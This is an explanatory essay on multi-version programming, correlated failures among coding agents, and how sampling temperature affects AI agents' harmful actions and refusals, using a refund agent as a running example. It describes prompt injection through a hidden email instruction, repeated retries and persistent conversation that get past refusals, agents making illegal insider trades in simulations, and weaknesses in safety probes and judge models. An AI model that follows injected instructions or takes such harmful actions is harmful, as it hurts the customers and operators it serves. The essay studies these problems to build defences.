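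*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether independently built versions of a program fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simplified anti-missile system. Each program read radar data, evaluated 15 conditions and decided whether to launch an interceptor. The students could consult any reference book but not discuss the project with each other.

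Each version entered the experiment once it had passed 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on the same million inputs and compared every output with that of a heavily tested reference program. A version failed a test if any of its 241 results was wrong.

The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1 percent of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, when about 126 would be expected if they failed independently. Eight programs failed together on two of those inputs.

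Many of the shared failures involved programs from both universities, so they did not come from one school's teaching. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not after rounding. Three points lie on a straight line when the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, and other students checked for only one of these values. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed whenever the second did. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group also made several of the same mistakes as others.

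Voting still reduced failures. A single program failed on about 700 inputs per million on average, and a vote of three failed on about 40. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, a vote of three would have failed on about 1. These are averages over all possible groups of three. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) point out in *Modelling software design diversity* that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

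### The dispute over the experiment

Avizienis and three of his former students objected that the experiment had not tested N-version programming as they practiced it. They said that the programming process was casual, that the programmers were "classroom programmers" and that there were too few acceptance tests. They argued that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults before the programs entered use.

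Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answer that their programs failed less often than those in any of the critics' own experiments with published failure rates. They also cite a NASA study of 20 programs, developed by a process closer to the one the critics recommended. That study also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently, although a vote of three again failed far less often than a single program, on 0.02 percent of inputs compared with 0.6 percent.

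The critics' best evidence was a six-version experiment at UCLA. Developers removed 82 faults before accepting the programs, and only two of these were identical. But the published results included only counts of faults in the code, not tests of whether the programs failed together. The number of shared faults can differ widely from the number of joint failures. In the 1986 experiment, the cosine mistake appeared in four programs but made them fail together on only eight inputs, while seemingly unrelated faults sometimes caused failures on the same input.

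The UCLA figures also suggest that testing removes individual mistakes more easily than shared ones. After acceptance, testers and reviewers found eleven more faults, of which two were identical, a much higher share than before. The numbers are tiny, but the pattern is plausible because the people who write the tests may overlook the same cases as most programmers.

Another objection was that Knight and Leveson counted a vote as failed whenever most versions were wrong, even if their wrong outputs differed. One critic argued that the system gives a wrong result only when the wrong outputs match. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that produces no output has also failed. A flight controller often can't stop when the outputs differ, but a refund system can stop and ask a person.

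Neither side had shown whether a stricter process reduces shared failures. Knight and Leveson claimed only that the versions written for their problem did not fail independently, and that safety calculations should not assume independence.

### Why independent teams fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that versions can fail together even if their programmers never influence each other, because some inputs are harder than others.

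Imagine all the programs that teams might write from a specification. For an input $x$, let $\theta(x)$ be the share of those programs that fail on it. This is the input's difficulty. If two teams work independently, the chance that both programs fail on that particular input is $\theta(x)^2$. To get the chance of a joint failure in use, average this over all inputs, weighted by how often each occurs. The variance of any quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average, so

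$$P(\text{both fail}) = \mathbb{E}[\theta^2] = \mu^2 + \text{Var}(\theta)$$

Here $\mu$ is the average failure rate of a single version. If versions failed independently, two would fail together with probability $\mu^2$. The actual probability is higher by the variance of difficulty, which is zero only if every input is equally hard. A low failure rate therefore doesn't make versions independent. One version's failure is evidence that the input is hard, so the other is more likely to fail too.

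Suppose several teams each write a program to check refunds. On 1 percent of cases, such as those where two customers share a name, each program has a 50 percent chance of failing. On the rest, each has a 0.5 percent chance. A single program then fails on about 1 percent of all cases. Two programs both fail on 0.25 percent of cases, about 25 times as often as they would if their failures were independent. The table shows how often a majority fails.

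| Programs voting | Actual failure rate | Rate predicted by independence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 0.51% | 0.03% |
| 5 | 0.50% | 0.001% |

Voting removes nearly all failures on easy cases, but on hard cases a majority is as likely to be wrong as a single program. The failure rate can't fall below 0.5 percent, however many programs the operator adds.

Adding versions can make a vote less reliable. If each program has a 60 percent chance of failing on each of the hard cases, one program fails on 1.1 percent of all cases, a vote of three on 0.66 percent and a vote of five on 0.68 percent. Eckhardt and Lee found the same pattern in one of their examples, where seven versions were better than any larger number. They also proved that voting can't increase the average failure rate if no input makes more than half of all possible versions fail.

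Even when voting works well, shared difficulty can greatly increase the number of versions needed. In another of their examples, a single version fails about once in 5,000 inputs. Five versions would bring the failure rate below one in a billion if they failed independently, but it takes seventeen when the variation in difficulty is included.

The formula averages over all the versions teams might have written. A particular pair may do better, for instance if the two programs fail on entirely different inputs. Nobody can calculate the variance for a new project in advance, because estimating an input's difficulty would require many programs written from the same specification.

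### Making the versions different on purpose

Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model in 1989 to teams that deliberately use different methods, such as different programming languages or testing procedures. Each method then has its own difficulty for each input, $\theta_A(x)$ and $\theta_B(x)$. The chance that both versions fail is the average of the product of these difficulties:

$$P(\text{both fail}) = \mu_A\mu_B + \text{Cov}(\theta_A,\theta_B)$$

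A covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative. It is negative when inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, and the versions then fail together less often than independence predicts.

In the refund example, suppose that the 1 percent of cases that are hard for method A are different from the 1 percent that are hard for method B. The two programs then fail together on only 0.007 percent of cases, slightly below the 0.010 percent expected if their failures were independent. When the same cases were hard for both methods, the figure was 0.25 percent. The rate of joint failure depends on whether the methods have different weaknesses, and programs that look different can still share the same ones.

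### Forty-eight versions by coding agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with agents as the programmers. They gave the original specification to 23 models in five coding tools, including Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor, and asked each model for one program in Python, one in Rust and one in Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed 200 tests. Most of the other attempts produced no usable program.

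In a million further tests, 27 of the 48 programs never failed. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, whereas about 115 would be expected if they failed independently. Ron and colleagues then calculated the result of a majority vote for each of the 17,296 possible groups of three programs.

| | Single programs | Votes of three |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures per million inputs | 387 | 131 |
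| Share with no observed failures | 56% | 68% |
| Most failures | 10,469 | 419 |

Ron and colleagues conclude that N-version programming with agents is useful. The figures support this, but one bad program accounts for much of the improvement. It caused more than half of the individual failures, and without it a single program would have averaged 173 failures. Voting protects an operator who picks such a program by accident, since two better ones outvote it. A longer acceptance test could also have caught it, because a program with its failure rate has a 12 percent chance of passing 200 tests but almost no chance of passing 1,000. Unlike voting, however, testing requires known right answers.

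The remaining failures all occurred in 5,452 of the groups, which averaged 416 failures each, close to the maximum of 419. The other 11,844 groups had none. This suggests that in most of the failing groups, at least two of the three members contained the same mistake.

That mistake was in geometry. Two of the launch conditions ask whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points. When the points form a long, flat triangle, a much smaller circle can contain them, so these programs gave the wrong answer. The mistake appeared in all three programming languages and in programs from several companies' models.

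The paper attributes most shared failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. The circle mistake looks more like a common misconception about a clear requirement, like the students' mistakes with angles. The specification also contained a real ambiguity. Some programs measured an angle from the other side, which is mathematically equivalent, but the rounding tolerance in the required comparison function gave a different result in borderline cases.

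Changing the tool and model together seems to have helped only a little. When both programs in a pair failed at least once, they failed on exactly the same inputs in 65 percent of pairs from the same coding tool and 55 percent of pairs from different tools. The experiment can't separate the effect of the tool from that of the model, because each tool ran a different set of models, usually its own company's. It also can't show how much more changing either one helps than resampling does, because each combination of tool and model wrote only one program.

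### Which kind of diversity helps most?

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, compared different models with repeated samples from one model. Twelve models wrote programs for 224 programming-contest problems, using five languages and three kinds of prompt, with five samples for each combination. The researchers discarded programs that failed three basic tests and combined the rest by voting.

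A single program was fully correct 88 percent of the time, a vote of three 90 percent and a vote of five 91 percent. Nogueira and colleagues estimated how much voting would have gained if the same programs had failed independently. Votes of three achieved 43 percent of that gain, and votes of five achieved 44 percent.

The next table gives the same measure for groups whose members had something in common and for groups that mixed at least two models, languages or prompts.

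| What varies | Three programs, same | Three programs, mixed | Five programs, same | Five programs, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 27% | 44% | 24% | 44% |
| Programming language | 37% | 44% | 37% | 44% |
| Kind of prompt | 41% | 44% | 42% | 44% |

Mixing models made the most difference, while varying the prompt made very little, even though one of the three prompts asked for unconventional solutions. An operator who samples one model three times would therefore gain more from adding a second model than from rewording the prompt.

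The choice of models also matters. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had the least similar failures of any pair, and voting among five programs from these two models achieved 69 percent of the possible gain. For one pair of weak models, adding more versions made results worse.

But even the best mixture did not beat the best single model. Programs by GPT-OSS alone were fully correct 98 percent of the time, while votes that combined it with GPT-4.1-mini, the most reliable pair, reached 97 percent. An operator should therefore find the strongest single model before paying for several. The twelve models did not include the strongest available in 2026, so the percentages may differ for current models.

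Differences in the code did not reliably predict differences in failures. On one problem, 34 faulty programs had 16 distinct patterns of failed tests, but when the researchers read the code, they traced most of the failures to the same mistake. The programs relied on totals, such as the size of a grid, and ignored how its values were arranged. Shared failures were also more pronounced on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum size, where a second program would be most useful as a check.

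The measure of possible gain treats all tests within a category as equally hard, the condition Eckhardt and Lee found necessary for independence. The 43 percent therefore measures real voting against an ideal that probably no set of versions could reach.

Studies of models answering questions also find shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Models from the same company had more similar errors, but large and accurate models had highly correlated errors even across companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that models' mistakes become more similar as models become more capable.

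Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite for code, where the stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models. The results may conflict because Kim and colleagues measured whether two wrong answers match, while Nogueira and colleagues measured whether two programs fail the same tests. Two strong models may rarely fail on the same question, yet still give the same plausible wrong answer when they do. Operators can more safely judge the overlap by measuring it on the agent's own tasks than by inferring it from which companies built the models.

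In both 2026 experiments, agents or models wrote programs, which are easy to run on a million inputs. Models that propose actions in a live system also differ in what they look up and when, so the experiments' percentages may not apply to them.

### A wrong specification defeats every version

Some failures affect every version, however different the models are. Suppose a company allows refunds for 14 days, but the policy document given to the agents lists 30 days. Three models that follow the document will all wrongly vote to approve a refund on day 20, so comparing their votes can't reveal the error.

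Separating the teams can make such errors harder to find. According to Littlewood and colleagues, Boeing decided against separately written software for its 777 because this would have restricted communication between the software and system engineers. Boeing considered that communication an important defense against mistakes in the requirements. For the refund agents, spending an hour with the person who wrote the policy may prevent more wrong payments than adding a fourth model.

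### A poisoned input can reach every version

An attacker can exploit an input that all versions share. If a customer's email contains hidden instructions to pay a refund, all three models that read the email receive the attack. Eckhardt and Lee's average weights each input by how often it occurs in normal use, but an attacker can search for an input that defeats most versions and send it repeatedly. In the refund example, once an attacker finds one of the hard cases, the vote fails half the time instead of 0.5 percent of the time.

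Aircraft designers reduce a similar danger by measuring speed or altitude with instruments that work on different physical principles. A refund system could likewise use one model to read the customer's email and a separate check that uses only the order and payment records. Instructions hidden in the email would then never reach the check, though it would still fail if the attacker had also changed the records.

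Changing the input slightly takes less work but is a less reliable defense. Paul Ammann and John Knight took inputs on which programs from the 1986 experiment had failed, altered them slightly and ran the programs again. The chance of another failure ranged from 0 to 99 percent, depending on the fault. Rewording a prompt may likewise help with some errors and not others.

### The voter can fail too

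Eckhardt and Lee assume a perfect voter, but a real voter is another program that can make mistakes, and every decision passes through it. If the voter chooses wrongly once in 1,000 cases, a system of three independent versions that would otherwise fail 3 times in 10,000 will fail more than once in 1,000, and the voter will cause most of those failures.

The way a voter compares outputs can also cause failures. Before the 1986 experiment, an earlier study had recorded apparent failures because correct programs rounded numbers differently. Knight and Leveson therefore gave all the students the same comparison function. In the 2026 experiment, the tolerance in that function turned a harmless difference in measuring angles into failures. A component that every version uses can cause the shared failures that separate development was supposed to prevent.

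Goel and colleagues found that language models acting as judges favor models similar to themselves. A language model used as the voter may therefore choose a wrong proposal if it is prone to the same mistake as the version that produced it.

Operators also need to test the voted system as a whole, because two versions that each fail once in 1,000 cases may fail together more often than once in a million. Ruling out rare failures of the whole system takes as many tests without a failure as it does for a single agent. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the much lower failure rates that life-critical systems require.

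## Does deterministic decoding make agents safer?

Greedy decoding makes an agent safer when its harmful actions are improbable, but more dangerous when the harmful action is the most probable one. In most tests of chat models, changing the temperature shifted the rate of compliance with harmful requests by only a few percentage points, and higher temperatures did not always increase it. In a test of an agent's actions, temperature changed the rate of harm by 48 percentage points for one model and hardly at all for others.

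Supporters of deterministic decoding argue that a greedy agent never draws an improbable token, that its tests are repeatable, and that investigators can replay an incident. Critics answer that the most probable action may be harmful, in which case every copy of the agent makes the same mistake and anyone who finds the mistake can trigger it again. They add that tests run with greedy decoding don't show what the agent would do when sampling.

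Greedy decoding and deterministic execution are often treated as the same thing in these arguments, but only greedy decoding changes how likely an agent is to take a harmful action. Both are mainly available to operators who run the model themselves.

### Rare harm disappears and common harm becomes certain

Suppose that in some cases the refund agent chooses between looking up an order and paying the wrong customer. A greedy agent with repeatable arithmetic never makes the wrong payment if its probability is 10 percent, and always makes it if its probability is 60 percent. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 moves these probabilities in the same directions but less far, from 10 to 1.2 percent and from 60 to 69 percent.

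The effect on the average depends on how common each kind of case is. In the table, the wrong payment has a probability of 60 percent in some cases and 10 percent in the rest.

| Share of cases at 60% | Wrong payments with sampling | Wrong payments with greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0% |
| 5% | 12.5% | 5% |
| 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 50% | 35% | 50% |

With these numbers, greedy decoding lowers the average only if the harmful action is the most probable one in fewer than a fifth of cases. The most probable action can also have a probability below 50 percent. If the wrong payment has a probability of 40 percent and two harmless actions have 30 percent each, a greedy agent always pays the wrong customer, while a sampling agent would choose a harmless action 60 percent of the time.

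### Temperature and refusals

Most of the evidence is about whether chat models refuse or answer harmful requests, not about how agents act. In 2023, Huang and colleagues reported that raising the temperature could make models comply with harmful requests more often, but later results are mixed.

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) sent 876 harmful requests to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model responded to every request five times at each of four temperatures. Another language model labeled each response as a refusal, a partial answer or a full answer. The table shows the percentage of requests whose five responses did not all get the same label.

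| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9 | 5.1 | 9.2 | 12.0 |
| 0.3 | 9.9 | 12.7 | 15.4 | 17.6 |
| 0.7 | 11.3 | 17.2 | 20.1 | 18.6 |
| 1.0 | 12.6 | 23.6 | 22.8 | 18.4 |

Greedy decoding made the labels more consistent but still left some variation. Some of that variation was probably numerical, because the software did not use deterministic execution. At temperature zero, Llama gave five identical responses to 73 percent of requests, while Qwen 2.5 did so for only 18 percent.

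The judge caused some of the variation too. Qwen 2.5 gave five identical responses to each of 154 requests, yet the judge labeled nine of these sets inconsistently, producing nine of the model's 81 mixed results at temperature zero. The judge probably caused more of them, since this check covers only requests where all five responses match exactly.

Consistent labels don't mean safe answers, since a model that fully answered every harmful request would be perfectly consistent. The four models gave full answers least often at a temperature of 1.0, in 3.0 percent of responses, perhaps because some responses became too incoherent to be useful. Larsen's recommendation to use low temperatures for safety-critical uses is reasonable for an operator who wants predictable refusals, but the experiment gives no sign that it would reduce harmful answers.

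The least stable requests also tended to be borderline. Fewer than 16 of 20 responses had the same label for 89 percent of the 112 requests about copyrighted material, but for none of the 15 requests about self-harm. The changes of label therefore often involved requests for something like a passage from a book.

Other studies measured how often models complied, and the effect of temperature differed between models. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned small Llama and Mistral models on ordinary instructions and then sent them 440 unsafe requests. The Llama models complied more often on average at a temperature of 0.7 than at zero, but the Mistral models showed no discernible difference. Even for Llama, the results from different training runs overlapped, so a researcher who had trained only one model might have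 found the opposite. In one case, changing only the random seed used in training moved the compliance rate from 73 to 82 percent.

The 440 requests came from *SORRY-Bench* (2024), which compared greedy decoding with a temperature of 0.7 on six models and found no significant difference. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) reports that harmfulness did not rise between temperatures of 0.6 and 1.0 in a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model.

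*Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services* (Dimino, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) tested nine open models on 989 requests for help with financial misconduct such as market manipulation. From temperature 0 to 1.0, the share of harmful answers rose by 0.5 to 3.4 percentage points for eight models and fell by 2.5 points for Qwen3-8B. The smallest changes may be due to chance, since one point is only about ten requests.

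These models usually gave harmful answers even under greedy decoding (to 53 to 92 percent of the requests), which left sampling little room to make things worse. Continuing the conversation after a refusal had a much larger effect, raising the range to 80 to 99.5 percent after up to five rounds, still with greedy decoding. For Nemotron-3-Nano-30B, raising the temperature to 1.0 added 0.6 percentage points, while continuing the conversation added 43. Greedy decoding is therefore a weak defense against a person who can change what the model reads.

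### Temperature and harmful actions

Few studies have compared an agent's harmful actions at different sampling temperatures. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) made this comparison in a simulation where an agent could trade illegally on inside information.

| Model | Illegal trades at temperature zero | Illegal trades with sampling |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 5.3% | 53.3% at a temperature of 0.6 |
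| Qwen3 235B | 1.7% | Up to about 30% |
| Mistral Small | 59–76% at every temperature | 59–76% at every temperature |
| Three other models | Near zero | Near zero |

Greedy decoding made the crime at least ten times rarer for DeepSeek and Qwen. This is the best evidence that it can make an agent safer, and the effect is much larger than in any of the refusal studies. But it would not have made Mistral Small safer, and three other models avoided the crime even without it.

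DeepSeek's result is possible because the agent writes text before it acts. Greedy decoding picks the most probable token at each point, which need not lead to the most probable action. If the agent made only a single choice between two actions, greedy decoding should pick the one it takes in more than half of samples. Suppose instead that the agent starts its reasoning in one of four ways. The most likely start, at 40 percent, mentions the law and never leads to a trade. The other three have a probability of 20 percent each and always lead to a trade. A sampling agent then trades in 60 percent of runs, but a greedy agent never does.

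Greedy decoding can also make harm more frequent. If the most likely start were the only one that led to a trade, a greedy agent would always trade, while a sampling agent would trade only 40 percent of the time. An operator therefore can't infer a greedy agent's behavior from how often a sampling agent does harm, and has to test the greedy agent itself.

Rewording the insider-trading scenario had an even larger effect than temperature, changing the rate of illegal trades by up to 89 points. Libert and colleagues also tested nine models at a temperature of 0.7 on three other dilemmas, such as whether to stop a chemical leak without a manager's approval. Rewording these dilemmas while keeping every morally relevant fact changed how often a model acted by up to 99 points. An operator who tests an agent that uses greedy decoding on one wording may find no harm and still get a harmful action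 when a customer phrases the request differently.

These scenarios are simpler than most agents' work. In each, a scripted history leads to a single decision, so the tests don't measure how temperature affects harm that develops over many steps. The clinical agents that placed orders in a simulated hospital worked through several steps. Lower temperatures made their orders more consistent, but the agents still failed most of their tasks.

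### Avoiding improbable tokens

Sampling occasionally picks a token that makes no sense in context. In a chat, this may produce an odd word, but a shell command has to be exact. *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (2026) shows how coding agents fail at high temperatures when their sampling method leaves many improbable tokens available. A stray character or broken quotation mark prevents the computer from reading a command. At a temperature of 2, such errors ended runs after three to nine steps.

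Greedy decoding prevents these errors, but so does excluding more of the low-probability tokens. With tight limits on which tokens the agent could draw, commands kept their format at every temperature tested. Ordinary top-p sampling is less reliable at high temperatures because the probability is spread so thinly that reaching the threshold takes a huge number of tokens. At a temperature of 1.5, top-p left a median of 28,000 to 143,000 candidate tokens per step for three of the models. For Gemma-4-31B the median was one, possibly because that model limits how large its token scores can get, and its success rate was about the same with every sampling method.

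A broken command usually fails. A wrong digit in a refund amount is more serious because the command is still valid. Excluding low-probability tokens from sampling prevents that error only if the wrong digit is improbable, and an action with a probability of 10 percent will survive most cutoffs.

Small models may also follow rules less well when they sample. In *Can LLMs Follow Simple Rules?* (2023), raising the temperature from zero to 0.9 reduced the average pass rate of Llama-2 7B, a very old model, by 12.4 percent. At the higher temperature, the model passed 224 of 1,695 test cases in all 32 attempts, failed 266 in all 32, and had mixed results on the other 1,205. Greedy decoding gives each of those mixed cases a fixed result, and these results were passes more often than the sampled ones were.

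### Repeatable tests and replay

When a developer edits an agent's instructions and the agent then behaves differently, the cause may be the edit or random sampling. With deterministic execution and a frozen test environment, only the edit can explain the change. Tests also need fewer repetitions at low temperatures. In Larsen's experiment, a single response from Llama got the same label as the majority of five responses for 98.7 percent of requests at temperature zero, compared with 90.3 percent at 1.0.

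Repeating a deterministic test a thousand times gives no more information than running it once. Even a harmless edit can change the agent's choice when two options are nearly tied, so an agent that fails one more test after the edit may not have become worse overall. To find out whether it has, the developer needs to test more cases and more wordings of each.

Deterministic execution is also useful after an incident, because replaying the run can help explain why the agent took the actions recorded in its trajectory. If the refund agent paid the wrong customer, an investigator can restore the run to just before the payment, remove one sentence from the customer's email and see whether the agent still pays.

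Reproducing an agent's run doesn't require greedy decoding. Deterministic execution can also reproduce a sampled run if the operator has saved the seed and the tool results. The investigator will also want to sample the decision many times from the same point, because a mistake that occurs in 2 of 100 samples calls for a different response from one that occurs in 90.

### What greedy tests miss

*Stochastic CHAOS* argues that deterministic decoding creates an illusion of safety. If a model gives a harmful answer to a certain request 1 percent of the time, there is about a 15 percent chance that at least one of 16 samples will be harmful. If the greedy answer is harmless, a greedy test of the same request will show no risk.

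*Stochastic CHAOS* also gives figures for seven models. For the weakest, Phi-2, harmful answers appear on 60 percent of requests under greedy decoding and on 75 percent with eight samples. For a version of DeepSeek-R1, the figures are 3 and 28 percent. The paper concludes that greedy tests miss a larger share of the risk in stronger models. However, it describes these numbers as the result of simulations, so they illustrate the argument but aren't evidence for it. Part of the gap also comes from giving the model eight attempts instead of one.

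The calculation for repeated samples is correct, though, and it is a good reason to test an agent with the settings it will use in practice. Some safety tests instead use a temperature at or near zero. *Agent-SafetyBench* (2024) runs agents at temperature zero by default to keep the results stable, and raises the temperature only when an agent fails to produce valid output. MLCommons, an industry consortium, used a temperature of 0.01 in an early safety benchmark and acknowledged that models might give more unsafe responses at higher temperatures. Results like these can't establish that agents are safe on hosted models that always sample.

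The argument is much weaker if the agent also runs greedily in use, because the harmful samples never appear on that exact input. But an agent rarely sees the same input twice, and a new name, date or order number may change a close decision. If 40 percent of samples in one case are harmful, a small change in the input may make the harmful action the greedy choice. Sampling can therefore be useful for testing even a greedy agent.

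### When every copy makes the same mistake

Suppose a thousand customers have nearly identical cases, and an agent that samples has a 60 percent chance of mishandling each one. It would mishandle about 600, while a greedy agent would probably mishandle them all. If the chance were 10 percent, the sampling agent would mishandle about 100 and the greedy agent probably none. Copies of a greedy agent are an extreme case of programs that share a mistake, so running more of them provides no protection.

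A repeatable failure is also useful to someone who wants to exploit it. If an agent grants an improper refund in 10 percent of attempts, a person who makes the same request ten times has a 65 percent chance of getting at least one. Against a greedy agent with repeatable arithmetic, the chance is either zero or 100 percent. Sampling offers little protection, since a dishonest customer only has to try more often, and some requests that a greedy agent would always refuse could then succeed.

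The same repeatability helps the operator fix the problem. The operator can reproduce the failure from one complaint and test a fix on that input with one more run. If a sampling agent makes a mistake in one run out of a thousand, the operator needs about 3,000 runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it again. A greedy agent's failure is therefore easier to fix, but it may do more damage before anyone notices it.

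### The cost to ability

Greedy decoding can make an agent less capable. The model cards for Alibaba's Qwen3 and DeepSeek's R1, both reasoning models from 2025, recommend sampling because the models may otherwise repeat themselves endlessly. The coding model DeepSWE-preview also solved far fewer problems at temperature zero.

*Scrouting* (2026) describes a model that searches a software project for the files a coding agent will need. On 450 tasks, it scored 0.110 with greedy decoding and 0.306 with one sample at a temperature of 0.9. With greedy decoding, the model mostly failed because it reported files on only 21 percent of tasks, compared with 72 percent with sampling. When it did report files, it found 52 percent of the right ones with greedy decoding and 43 percent with sampling.

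Greedy decoding cut the number of reports by 70 percent but improved the remaining ones by only about a fifth, so it mostly withheld answers that would have been nearly as good. An operator who wants an agent to act less often can do better by requiring several samples to agree before a consequential action.

*Stochastic CHAOS* makes a related point about reasoning errors, which it calls "collapsed failures" when the greedy answer is wrong but at least one sampled answer is right. Its figures for how often this happens are also simulated. An agent benefits from a right answer among its samples only if it can tell which one is right.

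### Greedy refusals with sampled answers

An operator can also use greedy decoding to decide whether to refuse and sampling for everything else, as *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) proposes. The model first writes a few tokens greedily, and the software compares them with a list of the model's typical refusal openings, such as "I'm sorry, but I". As soon as the text no longer matches any opening, the software discards it and samples a new response to the original request. If the text continues to match, the model finishes the refusal greedily and the user receives it.

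The check can be short because refusals begin so uniformly. On one set of requests, 87 of Qwen2.5's 91 refusals began with the same words. The method added 2 to 4 percent to the typical response time for requests that the model answered, whereas writing a complete greedy response first would have nearly doubled it.

Howard and colleagues tested seven models on 2,650 requests at a temperature of 2.0. When a model's greedy response was a refusal, it also refused 91.9 percent of the time with ordinary sampling and 98.3 percent of the time with the new method. The difference was larger over repeated samples. Depending on the model, 15 to 38 percent of the requests refused under greedy decoding got at least one coherent non-refusal in ten ordinary samples, compared with 2 to 12 percent with the new method.

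A temperature of 2.0 is much higher than agents normally use, so the benefit in practice would probably be smaller. The method also preserves whatever the model would do greedily, including its mistakes. It adds no protection if the greedy response is harmful, and if the model needlessly refuses a harmless request, it will do so more consistently. Sampling turned a harmless answer into a harmful one in only 0.7 to 1.4 percent of samples, but that could add up across millions of conversations.

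Howard and colleagues tested single responses of up to 128 tokens, not agents. An agent may choose a harmful action 30 steps into a task without ever writing anything that resembles a refusal. A developer could adapt the idea by allowing a refund only if greedy decoding and sampling both select it. In the original refund example, this would block the 9 percent of samples that select a refund, because the greedy choice is to look up the order. The check would not block a harmful action that was also the greedy choice.

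### Numerical noise in safety monitors

Some operators watch for harmful behavior with probes, which are small classifiers that use a language model's internal values to detect, for example, whether a conversation involves deception. Differences in rounding change those values slightly, so the same probe could give different results on the same request.

*Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) measured how often changing the batch size and the number format altered the verdicts of 768 probes on three models. When the probes read only the prompt, about one in 1,300 verdicts changed (0.076 percent). In FP32, the most precise format tested, changing the batch size altered none of about 200,000 verdicts.

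The verdicts were less stable when the probes ran on text that the model had generated. In bfloat16, changing the batch size caused greedy decoding to produce different text by the 20th token in 25 percent of cases. At that token, 12.9 percent of verdicts changed where the text had diverged, compared with 0.15 percent where it had not. Rounding thus affected the probes mainly by changing the text they classified. Some of those changed verdicts may have been correct, since the right verdict can depend on the text.

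Most of this did not show up in the average accuracy score. At the 20th token, 2.76 percent of verdicts changed, but accuracy changed by only 0.31 points because new errors and new corrections nearly canceled out. A company that stops an agent whenever a probe raises an alarm would still notice the individual changes. Khatri suggests generating the text with batch-invariant kernels, or passing the finished text through the model again in a fixed way before applying the probe.

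The probes in this study classified film reviews and spam, not harmful behavior. Khatri expects safety probes to be more sensitive because they must handle harder cases with very few false alarms, and under those conditions more classifications are close to the decision threshold.

### Limits that don't depend on the tokens

An operator can also restrict what happens after the model has chosen an action. Permissions determine which tools the agent can use and with what arguments. A confirmation step holds an action until a person approves it. Reversible operations, such as a payment that the company can cancel for 24 hours, leave time to correct a mistake.

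The table compares these measures for 100 cases in which the agent may pay the wrong customer, assuming that a reviewer catches nine out of ten wrong payments.

| Measure | Wrong payments when the probability is 0.1 | Wrong payments when the probability is 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 10 | 60 |
| Greedy decoding | 0 | 100 |
| Sampling and a reviewer | 1 | 6 |
| Greedy decoding and a reviewer | 0 | 10 |
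| No permission to pay | 0 | 0 |

Greedy decoding helps in one column and does harm in the other, while a reviewer helps in both. Removing the agent's permission to make payments prevents every wrong payment but also makes the agent useless for paying refunds. A narrower permission can still cap the losses, which greedy decoding can't do. If the payment tool rejects refunds above $50 and stops after 100 a day, the agent can't pay out more than $5,000 a day, whatever tokens it writes.

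These limits work only if ordinary code enforces them, because an agent may not follow an instruction such as "ask before you pay". If the payment tool itself waits for a person to click a button, the agent can't skip the approval. Such code is also much easier to test than a model. A developer can check that the tool rejects a $51 refund without considering every text that might lead the agent to request one.

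The reviewer is the least predictable part of this arrangement. Someone who approves hundreds of correct payments a day may stop reading them carefully. The reviewer may also struggle with the same cases as the agent, such as two customers who share a name, and would then catch fewer than nine in ten mistakes. With a greedy agent, a reviewer who misunderstands one type of case may approve the same mistake every time it appears. It makes sense to reserve confirmation for the few actions that are hard to undo, so that each request gets proper attention.

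Making an action reversible avoids some of that work, but only if someone notices the mistake in time. For example, a company can cancel a pending payment when the rightful customer complains the next morning. Once a stranger has read private information in an email, the disclosure is irreversible, so an agent that handles such information needs limits on whom it can write to, whether or not it uses deterministic decoding.
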